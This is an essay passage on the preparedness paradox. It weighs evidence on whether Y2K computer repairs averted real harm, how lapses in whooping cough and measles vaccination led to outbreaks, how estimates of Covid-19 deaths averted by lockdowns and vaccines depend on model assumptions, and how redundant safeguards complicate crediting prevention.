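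Thomas had led Deloitte's international Y2K repair business, so he had a professional interest in the work having been worthwhile. Some of his evidence comes from people with the same interest, such as his own consultants, who told him that BP's oil exploration arm thought a single error they had found justified its whole Y2K programme. But he admits that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat, and the Kraft and Chrysler results came from the companies that ran the tests.

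Some failures did occur. In the last days of December 1999, British shops lost an estimated $5 million in sales when card machines that looked four working days ahead began rejecting valid cards. The Senate committee listed hundreds of problems after the date. One caused a one-day delay to $50 million in payments under Medicare, the American health programme for older people. Another disabled seven of the Navajo Nation police's eight dispatch servers until 19 January. Most were much smaller, and the committee warned that it could not verify every incident or attribute it to Y2K. The same warning applies to Thomas's list, which includes 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns sourced to a news page that has since disappeared. For nuclear plants, the committee listed mostly minor faults in non-safety systems.

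A few of the failures came from the repairs themselves. According to Thomas, a faulty fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

The Senate committee thought that the full number of failures would never come out, because neither companies nor governments had any incentive to report them. Thirty-two countries, including Britain, Germany and Brazil, reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had described many in those countries. The committee's first report found that, before the date change, many companies had also disclosed as little as they could, for fear of lawsuits and of losing ground to competitors. The published lists are therefore incomplete, but under-reporting can't explain the absence of the disasters that some people had predicted, because a company can't hide a blackout the way it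 can hide a billing error.

### Quiggin's case for fix on failure

The economist John Quiggin argued before 2000 that the danger was small, and he has not changed his mind. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems but argues that most of the money was wasted. For most systems he would have preferred "fix on failure", which means repairing faults after they appear instead of searching for them beforehand. He made an exception for a few mission-critical systems that must respond continuously to new data, such as those used for aircraft navigation.

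Part of his case is that organisations already lived with unreliable computers. Software has always contained errors, and date calculations are especially prone to them. Engineers who build systems that must not fail therefore add independent backups or design the system to fail safely, as when railway crossing gates drop if the power goes off. Earlier leap years must have produced many wrong dates, but nobody had thought them worth reporting.

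Quiggin's most original argument draws on evidence from 1999, when many organisations' accounting systems had to handle the new date months early because their 2000 financial year began in April or July. Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero critical failures, even without further repairs.

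This was good evidence against a general collapse, but it doesn't support an estimate of exactly zero. By the rule of three, the expected number of critical failures could still be as high as three after a year with none, so five or six could have occurred in 2000. Many organisations had also repaired their accounting software before the financial year began. The new financial year tested that software but not the clocks in computers and machines, which did not reach 2000 until January.

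Quiggin also complains that nobody properly evaluated the results. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and then published a 17-page report that did not try to compare costs and benefits. The journalist Farhad Manjoo makes the same point about the wider effort in WNYC Studios' *The Last Worst Time*, although he believes the repairs prevented real problems.

Fix on failure depends on someone noticing the failure in time. Thomas describes a case in which nobody did. Nine British hospitals used a computer system to help estimate each pregnant woman's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, which rises steeply with age. From January 2000 the system handled the women's dates of birth wrongly and gave more than 150 of them incorrect results. Some were at high risk but were told they needed no further tests. The fault was discovered only after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that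 an unusual number of babies were being born with the condition, when correcting the program could no longer help those families.

### Anderson's survey of Cambridge University

Critics who say a danger was small after little has gone wrong may be influenced by hindsight. The computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999) avoided this problem by publishing his doubts in *The Millennium Bug* on 11 December 1999, three weeks before the new year.

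He took the bug seriously before he became a sceptic. In 1996 he bought a secluded country house with a well and a wood stove, partly in case the bug caused civil unrest. In July 1998 he gave his university the following estimates, which he thought were typical among engineers working on the problem.

| Outcome for Britain | Anderson's probability, July 1998 |
| --- | --- |
| Serious national disruption, such as a power failure lasting more than two days | 5% |
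| Lesser but significant disruption, such as the loss of some local utilities | 15% |
| Indirect disruption from business failures overseas | 60% |
| No measurable damage to the economy | 20% |

Cambridge then surveyed its own equipment. The university was a useful sample because its more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges treated patients, ran laboratories, housed students and operated aircraft. Most systems were fine. Many of the others only needed someone to reset the date in January, or would print a wrong date that nobody cared about. Suppliers had provided patches for the expensive equipment, such as scanners. The university had to replace a small number of systems, including some radiation counters, two systems that controlled entry to buildings and three intruder alarms.

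Anderson found that none of the faults would have seriously affected operations if the university had ignored them until January. He pointed out that when an electronic door fails, someone can fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. A lockout of workers like the one in Chrysler's result would therefore be a real problem, but probably a short one. The accounting system caused more worry, but departments could have run two copies for a while, one for old orders and one for new, or written cheques by hand. He called the university's effort "instructive rather than effective" and thought that the average small business owner who had done nothing was probably behaving rationally.

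Anderson's survey is strong evidence about small and medium-sized organisations, but it doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had done anything. Cambridge relied on patches from its suppliers, who had already done part of the repair work. Anderson also didn't extend his conclusion to banks, and he still thought one might collapse because it had failed to repair its central systems.

### What experts expected by 1999

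Loeb thinks that people now remember the wildest forecasts and forget the expert ones. In an interview published as KSJD's *Y2K* (2024), he says that by the start of 1999 computer specialists and the officials working on the problem expected nothing worse than "a bump in the road". Late that year, the U.S. Department of Commerce predicted that Y2K would have no lasting effect on the size of the economy. If Loeb is right, the quiet New Year was consistent with what the experts had predicted, since they expected it because the work was nearly finished. Loeb adds that people often remember a crisis as a joke when others did what it required.

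In a 2026 essay, Loeb calls Y2K "a challenge that was successfully met" but puts more weight on what it revealed about society's dependence on computers. In a 2024 article quoted by Purdue University, he compared the Y2K warnings with that year's CrowdStrike outage, when one mundane fault disrupted computers in many places at once. The outage shows that a small software error can do widespread damage, but it doesn't show how many of the Y2K repairs were needed. Loeb's account of the forecasts also fits some countries better than others.

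Official forecasts were much gloomier for countries that had started repairs late. A quasi-official British body advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year, and the American and Australian governments withdrew some embassy staff from countries they considered unprepared. Those countries also had little trouble, which the Senate committee found "somewhat surprising". This result is harder for defenders of the repairs to explain, because they had predicted harm in places where people had not made them.

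### Were those who did little a fair comparison group?

Sceptics rely heavily on this result. *Execs back Y2K spending all the way* (Hoffman and King, 2000) reported that Wall Street had spent roughly $5 billion and Russia next to nothing, and that both came through with almost no problems. Quiggin prefers the example of Italy, a rich country with many computers, whose official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. Before the date change, Anderson had noticed that British companies were spending hundreds of millions of pounds while Korean and Czech companies with similar equipment did nothing, and he thought they couldn't both be right.

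They could both have been right if the countries that spent less had less to repair or could repair it more cheaply. Defenders of the work offer both explanations. Koskinen says that many power and telephone systems in poorer countries still used analogue controls, which did not depend on dates. Late starters also benefited from what others had learned. Establishing that lifts were not at risk took about a year of testing, and after that nobody else needed to check them. In 1996, experts expected repairs to cost $1 to $2 per line of code. According to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under the United Nations, automatic tools eventually cut this to a few pennies.

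The Senate committee adds that people underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999. Multinational companies repaired their foreign branches and pressed their host countries to prepare. Many organisations had extra staff standing by or switched to manual operation over the New Year. Most fixes outside the US temporarily set computers' clocks back, so we can't tell how those computers would have handled the real date.

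Quiggin disputes two of these explanations. He accepts that very poor countries may have had few computers to worry about but calls the argument absurd for Italy. He says that if old programs were the main danger, the countries with the least advanced computers should have suffered most. He also doubts that late starters could borrow other people's work, because supporters of the repairs had insisted that someone must check vast numbers of individual devices. He asks why Australia didn't wait and borrow too if that worked.

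The figures for Italy weaken his first reply. Thomas quotes an index, compiled by the Cooperation Center, that divides each country's spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough substitute for its number of computer systems. Italy spent $97 per line, about half the US figure of $195. But this comparison overstates Italy's relative effort, because American organisations had started years earlier. The index uses a research firm's estimate of $34 billion for American spending in 1999, and the same firm put total American spending at $134 billion.

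The Center used the index to argue that countries' spending differed less than critics thought. Even so, the index ranges from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. Cheaper tools and a later start are unlikely to explain a difference that large, so probably some high spenders did more than they needed to, or some low spenders accepted risks that turned out to be small.

Quiggin's question about Australia is a good one, but it concerns what a single country should have done. If every country had waited, there would have been no tools, patches or test results to borrow. Italy's experience therefore shows how much a country could save by letting others go first, but not what would have happened if nobody had, which we would need to know to judge the worldwide effort.

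Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports that Stephen Horn, who chaired the House of Representatives' inquiry, argued that the government could not have wasted its money because private companies had also spent heavily, and their boards would not have permitted waste. This assumes that boards had no reason of their own to overspend, but Quiggin thinks fear of blame and lawsuits gave them one.

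It is fairer to compare businesses that used the same software and differed only in whether they had installed the update. The Senate committee lists several examples. Merchants who had not installed a free upgrade to one payment program charged their customers twice. Shops that had not updated another program could not settle their card transactions at the end of the day. A small trucking firm in Portland that had missed an upgrade could not open its accounts. These cases show that the faults were real and that the patches worked. They also show that many failures were mild, since a shop can refund a double charge.

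There is similar but weaker evidence from inside organisations. Quiggin repeated his case in a blog post, *An echo of Y2K* (John Q, 2009), and a reader replied that one part of his organisation had refused to cooperate with the repairs. That part broke down on New Year's Day, he wrote, with several days of serious consequences. He thought the same failure in banks and power plants would have been unpleasant but not catastrophic. This is one anonymous recollection from someone who had worked on the repairs.

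### Banks, embedded devices and small firms

The case for repair is strongest for large financial systems. Banks use dates to calculate interest and decide when deposits mature, and their programs contained millions of lines of code that nobody could correct in a few weeks. In 1986, Anderson worked for a bank whose new accounting software used two-digit years. His manager warned that 180-day deposits would go wrong 180 days before the end of 1999, followed by 90-day deposits and eventually ordinary accounts. The directors had already approved the software and did not want to hear the warning, and the bank later spent heavily on repairs.

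Koskinen says that without the repairs the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January and payroll systems would have failed. He was defending his own programme, and nobody can check his claim. But the exchange's repairs had cost about $30 million, a small sum compared with the cost of even a short closure. The sceptics largely agree about the most critical systems. Anderson was still worried about banks in December 1999, and the economist Quiggin, looking back after 25 years in *Y2K*, grants that the repairs were a success for programmers in large organisations with mission-critical systems.

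The remaining dispute is about how far that exception extends. When a reader pointed out that programs might miscalculate capital gains tax, Quiggin answered that such calculations go wrong all the time and that people mostly correct them afterwards. His answer is reasonable for a few wrong bills, but less so when thousands of institutions might make the same mistake in the same week, or when an error could go unnoticed for months, as it did in the British hospitals.

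Embedded devices (machines with a computer chip inside) turned out to be a much smaller problem than experts had feared. In late 1998 and early 1999, they expected 2–3% of embedded chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, according to the Senate committee, test results had lowered the predicted rate to 0.001%. Koskinen put the number of chips in the world at 30 to 50 billion. On those figures, the forecast fell from at least 600 million failures to between 300,000 and 500,000.

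Quiggin had explained in advance why most devices would be safe. Replacing a battery can reset a device's clock, so a machine that depended on the right date would already have failed. But some industrial controllers could depend on dates, as Kraft's tests also showed. On the last day of 1996, a control system at an aluminium plant subtracted the number of the day, 366, from 366. The program needed a positive number but got zero, and it shut the plant down, damaging equipment. This was a leap-year fault rather than a Y2K one. Koskinen distinguishes between the chips inside airport runway lights, which did not depend on the date, and the system that controlled the lights, which did.

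Engineers learned all this by testing, so the early searches were reasonable even though they found little. After that, it made sense to check the control systems and leave most other devices alone. Much of the remaining effort was over-prevention. Quiggin, who sat on the board of a government body that mainly produced reports, recalls advice to check whether microwave ovens were safe. One Cambridge department used the survey to request a new microwave oven.

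For most small firms, fix on failure was the right policy. The Senate committee listed malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France, and surveys found computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain, but no wave of closures followed. The American government's Y2K council said that small firms reported few problems because businesses tend not to mention those they can fix quickly. Quiggin takes this as an admission that his policy worked. The main exceptions were firms whose errors could hurt someone before anyone noticed, such as medical laboratories, and firms that could get a free patch, for which prevention cost almost nothing.

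Spending too much on repairs could also endanger a business. Lamonts Apparel, which ran 38 department stores in the American north-west, spent $10 million on new cash registers and other equipment, partly because of Y2K. It then filed for bankruptcy protection, blaming slow sales and the unexpected cost of its Y2K repairs.

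## Vaccination and Covid-19: counting deaths that did not occur

Vaccination offers better evidence about averted harm than the computer repairs made before 2000, because several countries largely stopped vaccinating against a disease and later resumed, while their neighbours kept vaccinating. Nearly every large organisation had repaired its computers, and nobody could repeat the date change without the repairs.

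### How a vaccine hides the disease

When a new vaccine arrives, most parents know the disease firsthand. Uptake rises and cases fall, until few parents or young doctors have seen a case. The vaccine still causes fevers and sore arms and, very rarely, serious harm. Some children also fall ill soon after an injection by coincidence, since nearly every small child gets several injections. These illnesses are now easier to see than the disease. Newspapers report them, some parents refuse the vaccine, and the number of unprotected children grows until the disease can spread again.

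Some of these parents misjudge the danger, which is the preparedness paradox, but others may judge it correctly. Suppose that a vaccine seriously harms one child in a million, and that the disease seriously harms one in a thousand of the children who catch it. If half of all unvaccinated children would catch the disease, refusing the vaccine carries a 500 in a million risk of serious harm, compared with 1 in a million for accepting it. But if other people's vaccinations have cut an unvaccinated child's chance of infection to 1 in 5,000, the risk from refusing is only 0.2 in a million. Refusing is then safer for the parent's own child, unless so many others also refuse that the chance of infection rises above 1 in 1,000.

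*Impact of Anti-Vaccine Movements on Pertussis Control* (Gangarosa, Galazka and colleagues, 1998) calls this a "tragedy of the commons", in which choices that make sense for each family together harm them all. The problem is close to Rose's paradox, and better information about past epidemics would not remove it.

### Whooping cough in Britain, Japan and Sweden

Whooping cough, or pertussis, is a bacterial infection that can last for months and causes pneumonia in about 15% of infected infants under six months. Many countries began vaccinating against it in the 1940s and 1950s with a "whole-cell" vaccine, made from entire killed bacteria. In the 1970s, uptake collapsed in three rich countries that had brought the disease under control.

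| Country | Uptake before | Uptake after | Whooping cough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | About 80% (1972) | 30% (1978) | 2,069 reported cases in 1972, more than 65,000 in 1978 |
| Japan | Nearly 80% (1974) | 10% (1976) | Few cases and no deaths in 1974, more than 13,000 cases and 41 deaths in 1979 |
| Sweden | 90% (1974) | 12% (1979) | More than 10,000 cases a year after the early 1980s |

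The Japanese and Swedish figures come from Gangarosa and colleagues. The British case numbers come from the Green Book, the government's immunisation handbook, which also records 12 deaths in 1978.

In Britain, uptake of the whooping cough vaccine began to fall with a 1974 report on 36 children who had developed severe neurological illness after vaccination. According to Gavi's *The 1970s whooping cough vaccine scare*, the doctors who wrote it knew that some such illnesses would follow an injection by chance, and that 12 of the children had shown warning signs, such as convulsions, beforehand. They still thought the vaccine was the likely cause in most cases. Uptake fell as low as 9% in some areas, and three epidemics followed. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review, recounts that an official study later concluded that the risk of brain damage was extremely low. Uptake recovered after a national reassessment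 of the vaccine and after the government began paying family doctors who met vaccination targets.

Japan comes closest to the simple version of the cycle. Activists there argued that vaccination against whooping cough was no longer needed because "there was practically no more pertussis in the community". When two infants died within 24 hours of an injection, the health ministry withdrew the vaccine, then allowed it again only for children over two, although the disease is most dangerous to younger children. Cases fell sharply after 1981, when Japan began to introduce an acellular vaccine, which contains only purified parts of the bacterium and has fewer side effects.

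In Sweden, doctors led the move away from whooping cough vaccination. In 1967 Justus Ström, an influential physician, argued that economic and medical progress had made the disease milder, so the vaccine might no longer be necessary. By 1975 Swedish paediatricians had also seen cases rise, some of them in vaccinated children, which gave them some reason to doubt this particular vaccine. In 1979 the Swedish medical society decided to wait for a better one. In 1980–1983 the yearly rate of whooping cough among children under five reached 3,370 per 100,000, or about one child in 30.

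Countries that kept vaccinating against whooping cough provide the comparison group. Hungary vaccinated almost every child from 1955, and its reported rate fell from more than 100 cases per 100,000 people to less than one, where it stayed for almost 30 years. Poland's rate fell to about one. Gangarosa and colleagues also compared neighbours, such as Norway with Sweden and Portugal with Spain, and found 10 to 100 times less whooping cough in the better-protected country. In East Germany, where vaccination was compulsory, uptake was 95% in 1989 and the yearly rate during the 1980s was one or two per 100,000. In West Germany, only about 11% of children born in 1976 or 1983 had received the vaccine, and more than a third of the children born in those years caught the disease.

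These ratios are rough. Doctors miss many cases, countries count them differently, and West Germany did not require doctors to report whooping cough at all. A rich country might also record more cases because its doctors look harder for them. But better detection can't easily explain why cases rose within a country after it stopped vaccinating and fell after it resumed, or why children began dying again in Japan. Ström's explanation doesn't account for the rise in cases either, because Sweden did not become poorer or its medicine worse in the 1970s.

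The episode is weaker evidence about why people stopped vaccinating. In Italy fewer than 40% of children under five had received the vaccine in 1985, yet in a later survey 87% of mothers called whooping cough dangerous and the same share said they would follow their paediatrician's advice. In some regions only a fifth of paediatricians recommended the vaccine. *The pertussis vaccine controversy in Great Britain, 1974-1986*, a historical essay, traces British refusal to a suspicion of vaccines dating from the compulsory vaccination laws of the nineteenth century. If that is right, the rarity of whooping cough gave an opportunity to a movement that already existed.

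More recent rises in whooping cough are harder to interpret. They have occurred even where vaccine uptake increased, and *Evaluation of Whole-Cell and Acellular Pertussis Vaccines* attributes them partly to the newer vaccines, whose protection wears off sooner.

### Measles returns to the United States

Before the vaccine, measles put an estimated 48,000 Americans in hospital each year and killed 400 to 500 (CDC, 2026). The United States declared measles eliminated in 2000, meaning the virus no longer spread continuously within the country, although travellers still brought it in.

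The United States had 285 confirmed measles cases in 2024 and 2,289 in 2025. By 3 December 2026, the year's total had reached 6,943, the highest since 1991, according to CDC's *Ongoing Measles Transmission in the United States* (2026). Almost two thirds of those cases came after 6 August. Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026) puts the official death count at 12, up from three in 2025, and the number of people hospitalized at 775. About 97% of the patients were unvaccinated or had no known vaccination record.

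In November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), which certifies measles elimination in the Americas, withdrew that status from the United States, Mexico and Bolivia because the same strain of the virus had circulated in each country without interruption for at least 12 months (Xinhua, *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status*, 2026). Canada had lost its status for the same reason a year earlier (PAHO, 2025).

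Vaccination fell before the outbreaks grew. The share of American kindergartners who had received both doses of the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine fell from 95.2% in the 2019–2020 school year to 92.4% in 2025–2026, according to CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026). This 2.8-point fall matters because an epidemic depends on how many people the virus can infect. Two doses protect about 97% of those who receive them. If children without a full record had no protection, the unprotected share of kindergartners rose from about 7.7% to 10.4%, an increase of more than a third.

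Whether an outbreak grows depends on how many people each patient infects. In a population with no immunity, each measles patient infects at least about 12 others. With 7.7% of people unprotected, each would infect about 0.9 others (12 × 0.077) and outbreaks would die out, while with 10.4% unprotected, each would infect about 1.2 and outbreaks would grow. This calculation assumes that people mix evenly, which real populations don't. Many of the 2026 cases belong to one outbreak that spread to 24 states, largely within a close-knit community, and vaccination in such communities can be far below the national average.

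### Forgotten disease, distrust or poor access

In surveys, American parents who delay or skip childhood vaccines mainly cite worries about the vaccines themselves. In 2025 KFF, a health-research organisation, and the Washington Post asked parents whether they had ever delayed or skipped a childhood vaccine other than those for flu and Covid-19. About one in six had. Roughly two thirds of these parents gave side effects as a major reason, and about half said they did not trust the vaccines to be safe. About half also said that not all the recommended vaccines were necessary, as one would expect from people who no longer see the diseases. Far fewer mentioned cost or trouble getting an appointment.

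These answers can't fully separate distrust from forgetting. A parent who has never seen measles may cite side effects because they are the only harm she has heard of, and her grandmother might have accepted the same side effects without much thought. Parents who missed an appointment may also prefer to say they decided against the vaccine.

School records also show a rise in refusal, but access problems could explain more of the missing vaccinations there. The share of kindergartners exempt from one or more vaccines rose from 3.6% to 4.2% in a single year. Georgetown CCF's *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions and Less Vaccine Coverage* (2026) finds that medical exemptions have not increased since 2019–2020, so the entire increase since then comes from parents citing religious or personal reasons. But about 280,000 kindergartners had no record of a full MMR course, and only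 about 155,000 had an exemption of any kind, so at least 125,000 lacked the record even though no one had formally refused. Some had missed doses, and others had probably been vaccinated but not handed in the paperwork.

Not every new exemption means one more unvaccinated child. In the year that exemptions rose by 0.6 percentage points, MMR coverage fell by only 0.1 points. Some of the newly exempt children must have already lacked the MMR vaccine, or have received it and refused a different vaccine.

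If invisibility were the main cause, uptake should recover once people can see the disease. MMR vaccinations rose by 55% during New Mexico's 99-case outbreak in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *As US measles cases top 1,300, report details last year's outbreak* (2026), although health officials were also campaigning for them. But vaccine exemptions rose in 41 states in the school year after the first large outbreaks. Most families still had no direct experience of measles, since 2,289 cases amount to about one American in 150,000, and heavy news coverage did not reverse the trend. Forgetting the disease probably makes people more receptive to distrust, and news of distant outbreaks may not restore their trust.

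### Estimating deaths averted from Covid-19

The whooping cough reversals showed what happened without the vaccine. Covid-19 was a new disease, and nearly every country acted against it within a few weeks, so estimates of averted deaths rely heavily on models.

According to Spinney (2020), in *Christian Drosten*, Drosten was the German government's main expert on the virus and had blamed the "prevention paradox" for Germans' doubts about the closures. He also remarked, in English, "There is no glory in prevention," a line German newspapers usually credit to *Coronavirus-Update*, his 2020 podcast with the public broadcaster NDR.

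To put a number on what the doubters could not see, a modeller typically works in four steps:

1. Estimate past infections from recorded deaths. If 1% of infected people die, 5,000 deaths imply 500,000 infections about three weeks earlier. That percentage is the infection fatality rate.
2. Work out how fast the virus was spreading. The usual measure is the reproduction number, the average number of people whom each infected person infects.
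3. Run the epidemic again without the measure, for instance by keeping the reproduction number at its early level.
4. Subtract the actual deaths from the deaths in that imagined epidemic.

The third step produces the counterfactual, which cannot be determined from recorded deaths alone. For example, all four rows below are consistent with 5,000 recorded deaths in a country of 10 million people.

| Infection fatality rate | Share infected without the measure | Deaths without the measure | Deaths averted |
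| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 80% | 80,000 | 75,000 |
| 1% | 30% | 30,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.3% | 80% | 24,000 | 19,000 |
| 0.3% | 30% | 9,000 | 4,000 |

The share infected might be 30% instead of 80%, because frightened people would have stayed at home even without orders. Together, the two assumptions change the estimate almost twentyfold.

### Did lockdowns avert three million deaths?

Flaxman and colleagues (2020), at Imperial College London, applied this method to 11 European countries in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. They estimated that government measures, from school closures to full lockdowns, had averted about 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020, when the countries had recorded about 130,000. They also concluded that lockdown had cut the reproduction number by 81%, far more than any other measure.

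Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces the 3.1 million figure. The 11 countries have about 375 million people. The team used infection fatality rates of around 1% and an early reproduction number of 3.8, high enough to infect nearly everyone within months. If most of the 375 million were infected and around 1% of them died, there would be a little over three million deaths.

This counterfactual assumes that people would have kept behaving as they did in February even as deaths multiplied. The model also assumed that the reproduction number changed only on the dates when governments introduced measures, so any caution people adopted on their own at about the same time counted as an effect of the measures. The Imperial team stated this assumption, but many news reports left it out and credited lockdowns with preventing all three million deaths.

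There is good evidence that much of the caution was voluntary. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used mobile-phone records to compare visits to American businesses on either side of boundaries where only one side was under a stay-at-home order. Visits fell by 60%, and the orders explained only 7 percentage points of that drop. The comparison may understate the effect of orders, since an order in one county can alarm people in the next.

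Soltesz and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, criticised a different part of the work. They reran the Imperial team's own code and found that the data could not be used to separate the effects of individual measures. Most countries had introduced several measures within days of one another, and deaths follow infections by weeks, so many different estimates of each measure's effect fit the data about equally well. Sweden never locked down, but transmission fell there too, and the model fitted the Swedish data by assigning the country's ban on public events an effect that it assigned to such bans almost nowhere else. Soltesz and colleagues did not dispute that the measures as a whole had reduced the spread of the virus.

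In *Effect estimates of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions are non-robust and highly model-dependent*, Chin and colleagues (2021) compared the original model with a second one from the Imperial group, which used data on people's movements. In the second model, which fitted the data better, lockdown had little or no benefit because the reproduction number had usually dropped a long way before it began. But movement data include people's responses to earlier orders and to the expectation of a lockdown, so this result does not show that governments made no difference.

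Sweden also provides a check on the counterfactual. Scaled to Sweden's population, the Imperial scenario would mean about 87,000 deaths there by early May 2020. The country had about 3,000. It avoided nearly all of those deaths without a lockdown, through gathering limits, some school closures and considerable voluntary caution. But by the end of June it had more than 500 deaths per million people, compared with about 100 in neighbouring Denmark and fewer than 50 in neighbouring Norway, both of which had acted faster and more strictly.

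Estimates of deaths averted also depend on the period covered. Flaxman's figure stops in May 2020, so it counts a death as averted even if the person escaped infection in April and died of Covid-19 the next January. Sweden's excess mortality over 2020–2022 (deaths above the number expected from earlier years) was among the lowest in Europe. Strict early measures prevented deaths, rather than delaying them, mainly where they kept people uninfected until vaccines arrived.

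Drosten's critics were therefore wrong if they meant that the virus would have done little harm had everyone carried on as normal. They had a better case if they meant that some compulsory closures added little to what people were already doing. The three million figure is evidence against the first claim but has little bearing on the second.

### How many lives did the vaccines save?

Estimates of the deaths averted by Covid-19 vaccines differ widely. Watson and colleagues (2022), also at Imperial, estimated that vaccination averted 14.4 million deaths in 185 countries during its first year, from December 2020 to December 2021. That estimate was based on officially reported Covid-19 deaths. Because many countries had missed most of their Covid-19 deaths, the team also made an estimate using excess deaths, which came to 19.8 million. In *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19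 Vaccination During 2020-2024*, Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) estimated about 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 4 million, even though they covered a much longer period.

Ioannidis and colleagues attribute 57% of their total to the period of Omicron, the variant that spread worldwide from late 2021. That leaves about 1.1 million lives saved in roughly the year that Watson's team studied. Watson's estimates for that period are 13 to 18 times higher.

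Watson's team fitted a model of transmission to each country's deaths and ran it again without vaccines. Ioannidis's team multiplied the number of people vaccinated in each age group by the share who would have been infected, the infection fatality rate, and the vaccine's effectiveness against death. The second method leaves out people whom the vaccine protected indirectly, by slowing the spread of the virus. This explains only a little of the gap, since Watson's team attributed about 15.5 million of their 19.8 million to direct protection. Ioannidis's team assumed 75% effectiveness before Omicron, and raising that to 95% would increase their figure by only about a quarter. The remaining factor of about 11 has to come from different estimates of how many people would have caught the virus that year and how many of them would have died.

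Ioannidis has long argued for low fatality rates. In a 2021 review he put the global average at about 0.15%, and the 2025 estimate draws on similar work by his group, broken down by age. At 0.15%, infecting everyone on Earth would cause about 12 million deaths, so the 31.4 million deaths in one year in Watson's scenario without vaccines would be impossible. But the World Health Organization estimates 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, when a large part of the world had not yet caught the virus. Some of those deaths had other causes, such as delayed treatment, but 0.15% still looks too low as an average for the period before Omicron.

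Watson's counterfactual has a weakness too. The team assumed that without vaccines, people would have had as much contact as they actually did in 2021, when many countries were reopening because they had vaccines. Deaths that year would have been nearly three times as high in this scenario, and it is hard to believe that governments and frightened citizens would have reopened on the same schedule.

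Another method avoids both problems by starting from deaths among a partly vaccinated population. If a share *c* of people at risk have had a vaccine that prevents a share *e* of deaths, then

deaths averted = recorded deaths × *ce* / (1 − *ce*).

If 90% of older people are vaccinated and the vaccine is 80% effective against death, every 100 recorded deaths imply about 257 averted. Meslé and colleagues (2024) used this kind of calculation for 34 European countries and territories and estimated that vaccines had directly saved about 1.6 million lives by March 2023. The calculation does not require an infection fatality rate, but it is sensitive to effectiveness. At 90% effectiveness, the same 100 deaths imply 426 averted. Researchers mostly measured effectiveness by comparing people who chose vaccination with people who did not, which overestimates it if the vaccinated people were healthier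 to begin with. The randomised trials avoided this problem, as the 1954 polio vaccine trial had, but they were too small to measure deaths precisely.

If Meslé's figure is roughly right, Ioannidis's central estimate implies that vaccines saved fewer than a million lives in the rest of the world over a longer period. That seems too few, given how many older people in the Americas and Asia received vaccines before their first infection. The true number is probably at least several million, though these studies don't establish that it is near 20 million.

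All three teams find that the vaccines prevented more than a million deaths. Ioannidis's team estimates that 90% of the lives saved were those of people aged 60 and over, and Meslé's team estimates 96%. Ioannidis's team attributes only about 300 of its estimated 2.5 million averted deaths to vaccinating children and adolescents. Someone can therefore accept either team's estimate and still doubt the case for vaccinating healthy children.

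A count of averted deaths also misses part of the vaccines' benefit. If people would otherwise have stayed at home for another year, some of the benefit was that schools could open and people could visit relatives. This part of the benefit is larger the more cautious people would have been without vaccines.

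## Safety engineering: overlapping safeguards, near misses and the slow removal of protection

Engineers could stop repairing computers for 2000 once the date had passed, but preventive work in air traffic control or a chemical plant never ends. When it goes well, every day looks the same. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick called reliability a "dynamic non-event" because people keep making small corrections that leave nothing to notice. His essay *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (Weick, 2012), first published in 1987, draws on air traffic control and NASA. A controller slows one aircraft and turns another to keep them apart, and the passengers in both have an uneventful flight.

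Weick thought this could mislead the people doing the work as well as outsiders. Operators who see nothing happening may assume that nothing will happen if they do a little less.

When a system has only one safeguard, it at least makes sense to ask what would have happened without it. Most hazardous systems have several, and then even a correct answer can mislead.

### The catcher and the wall

In 1995 the philosopher Michael McDermott imagined someone catching a cricket ball that was heading for a brick wall with a window behind it. He asked whether the catch prevented the ball from breaking the window.

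If either the catcher or the wall had been absent, the other would have stopped the ball, so neither seems to have averted anything. With both absent, the window would have broken. Philosophers call this preemptive prevention, because the first safeguard acts before the second has a chance to. David Lewis spent much of his career explaining causes in terms of counterfactuals, and in *Causation as Influence* (2004) he concedes that the simplest version of that approach fails when causes are redundant.

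McDermott expected most people to deny at first that the catch had saved the window, but he thought an argument could change their minds. He argued that the catcher and the wall together kept the window safe, and since the ball never touched the wall, the credit must belong to the catcher. In 2000 John Collins replaced the wall with a second fielder, who would have caught the ball if the first had missed it. In this version, people are much more willing to credit the first catcher, although the second fielder would have saved the window just as the wall would have. Collins suggested that this is because a fielder could easily drop the ball, whereas it is far-fetched to imagine the ball going through a brick wall.

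His explanation suits engineering because engineers can often estimate how frequently a safeguard fails. If the second fielder drops one ball in five, the first catch removes a 20% risk to the window, whereas a catch in front of the wall removes almost no risk. Each safeguard therefore reduces risk more when the others are less reliable.

Other philosophers have asked which events count as causes. Schaffer, in *Overdetermining Causes*, argues that when two rocks hit a window at the same moment, each throw caused it to shatter, even though either alone would have been enough. One could similarly credit each of two barriers that act together, but this reasoning applies poorly to the wall, since the ball never reached it. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, doubts that there is a single causal relation. Hitchcock (2007) classes prevention as a secondary kind of dependence and leaves open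 whether it is causation at all.

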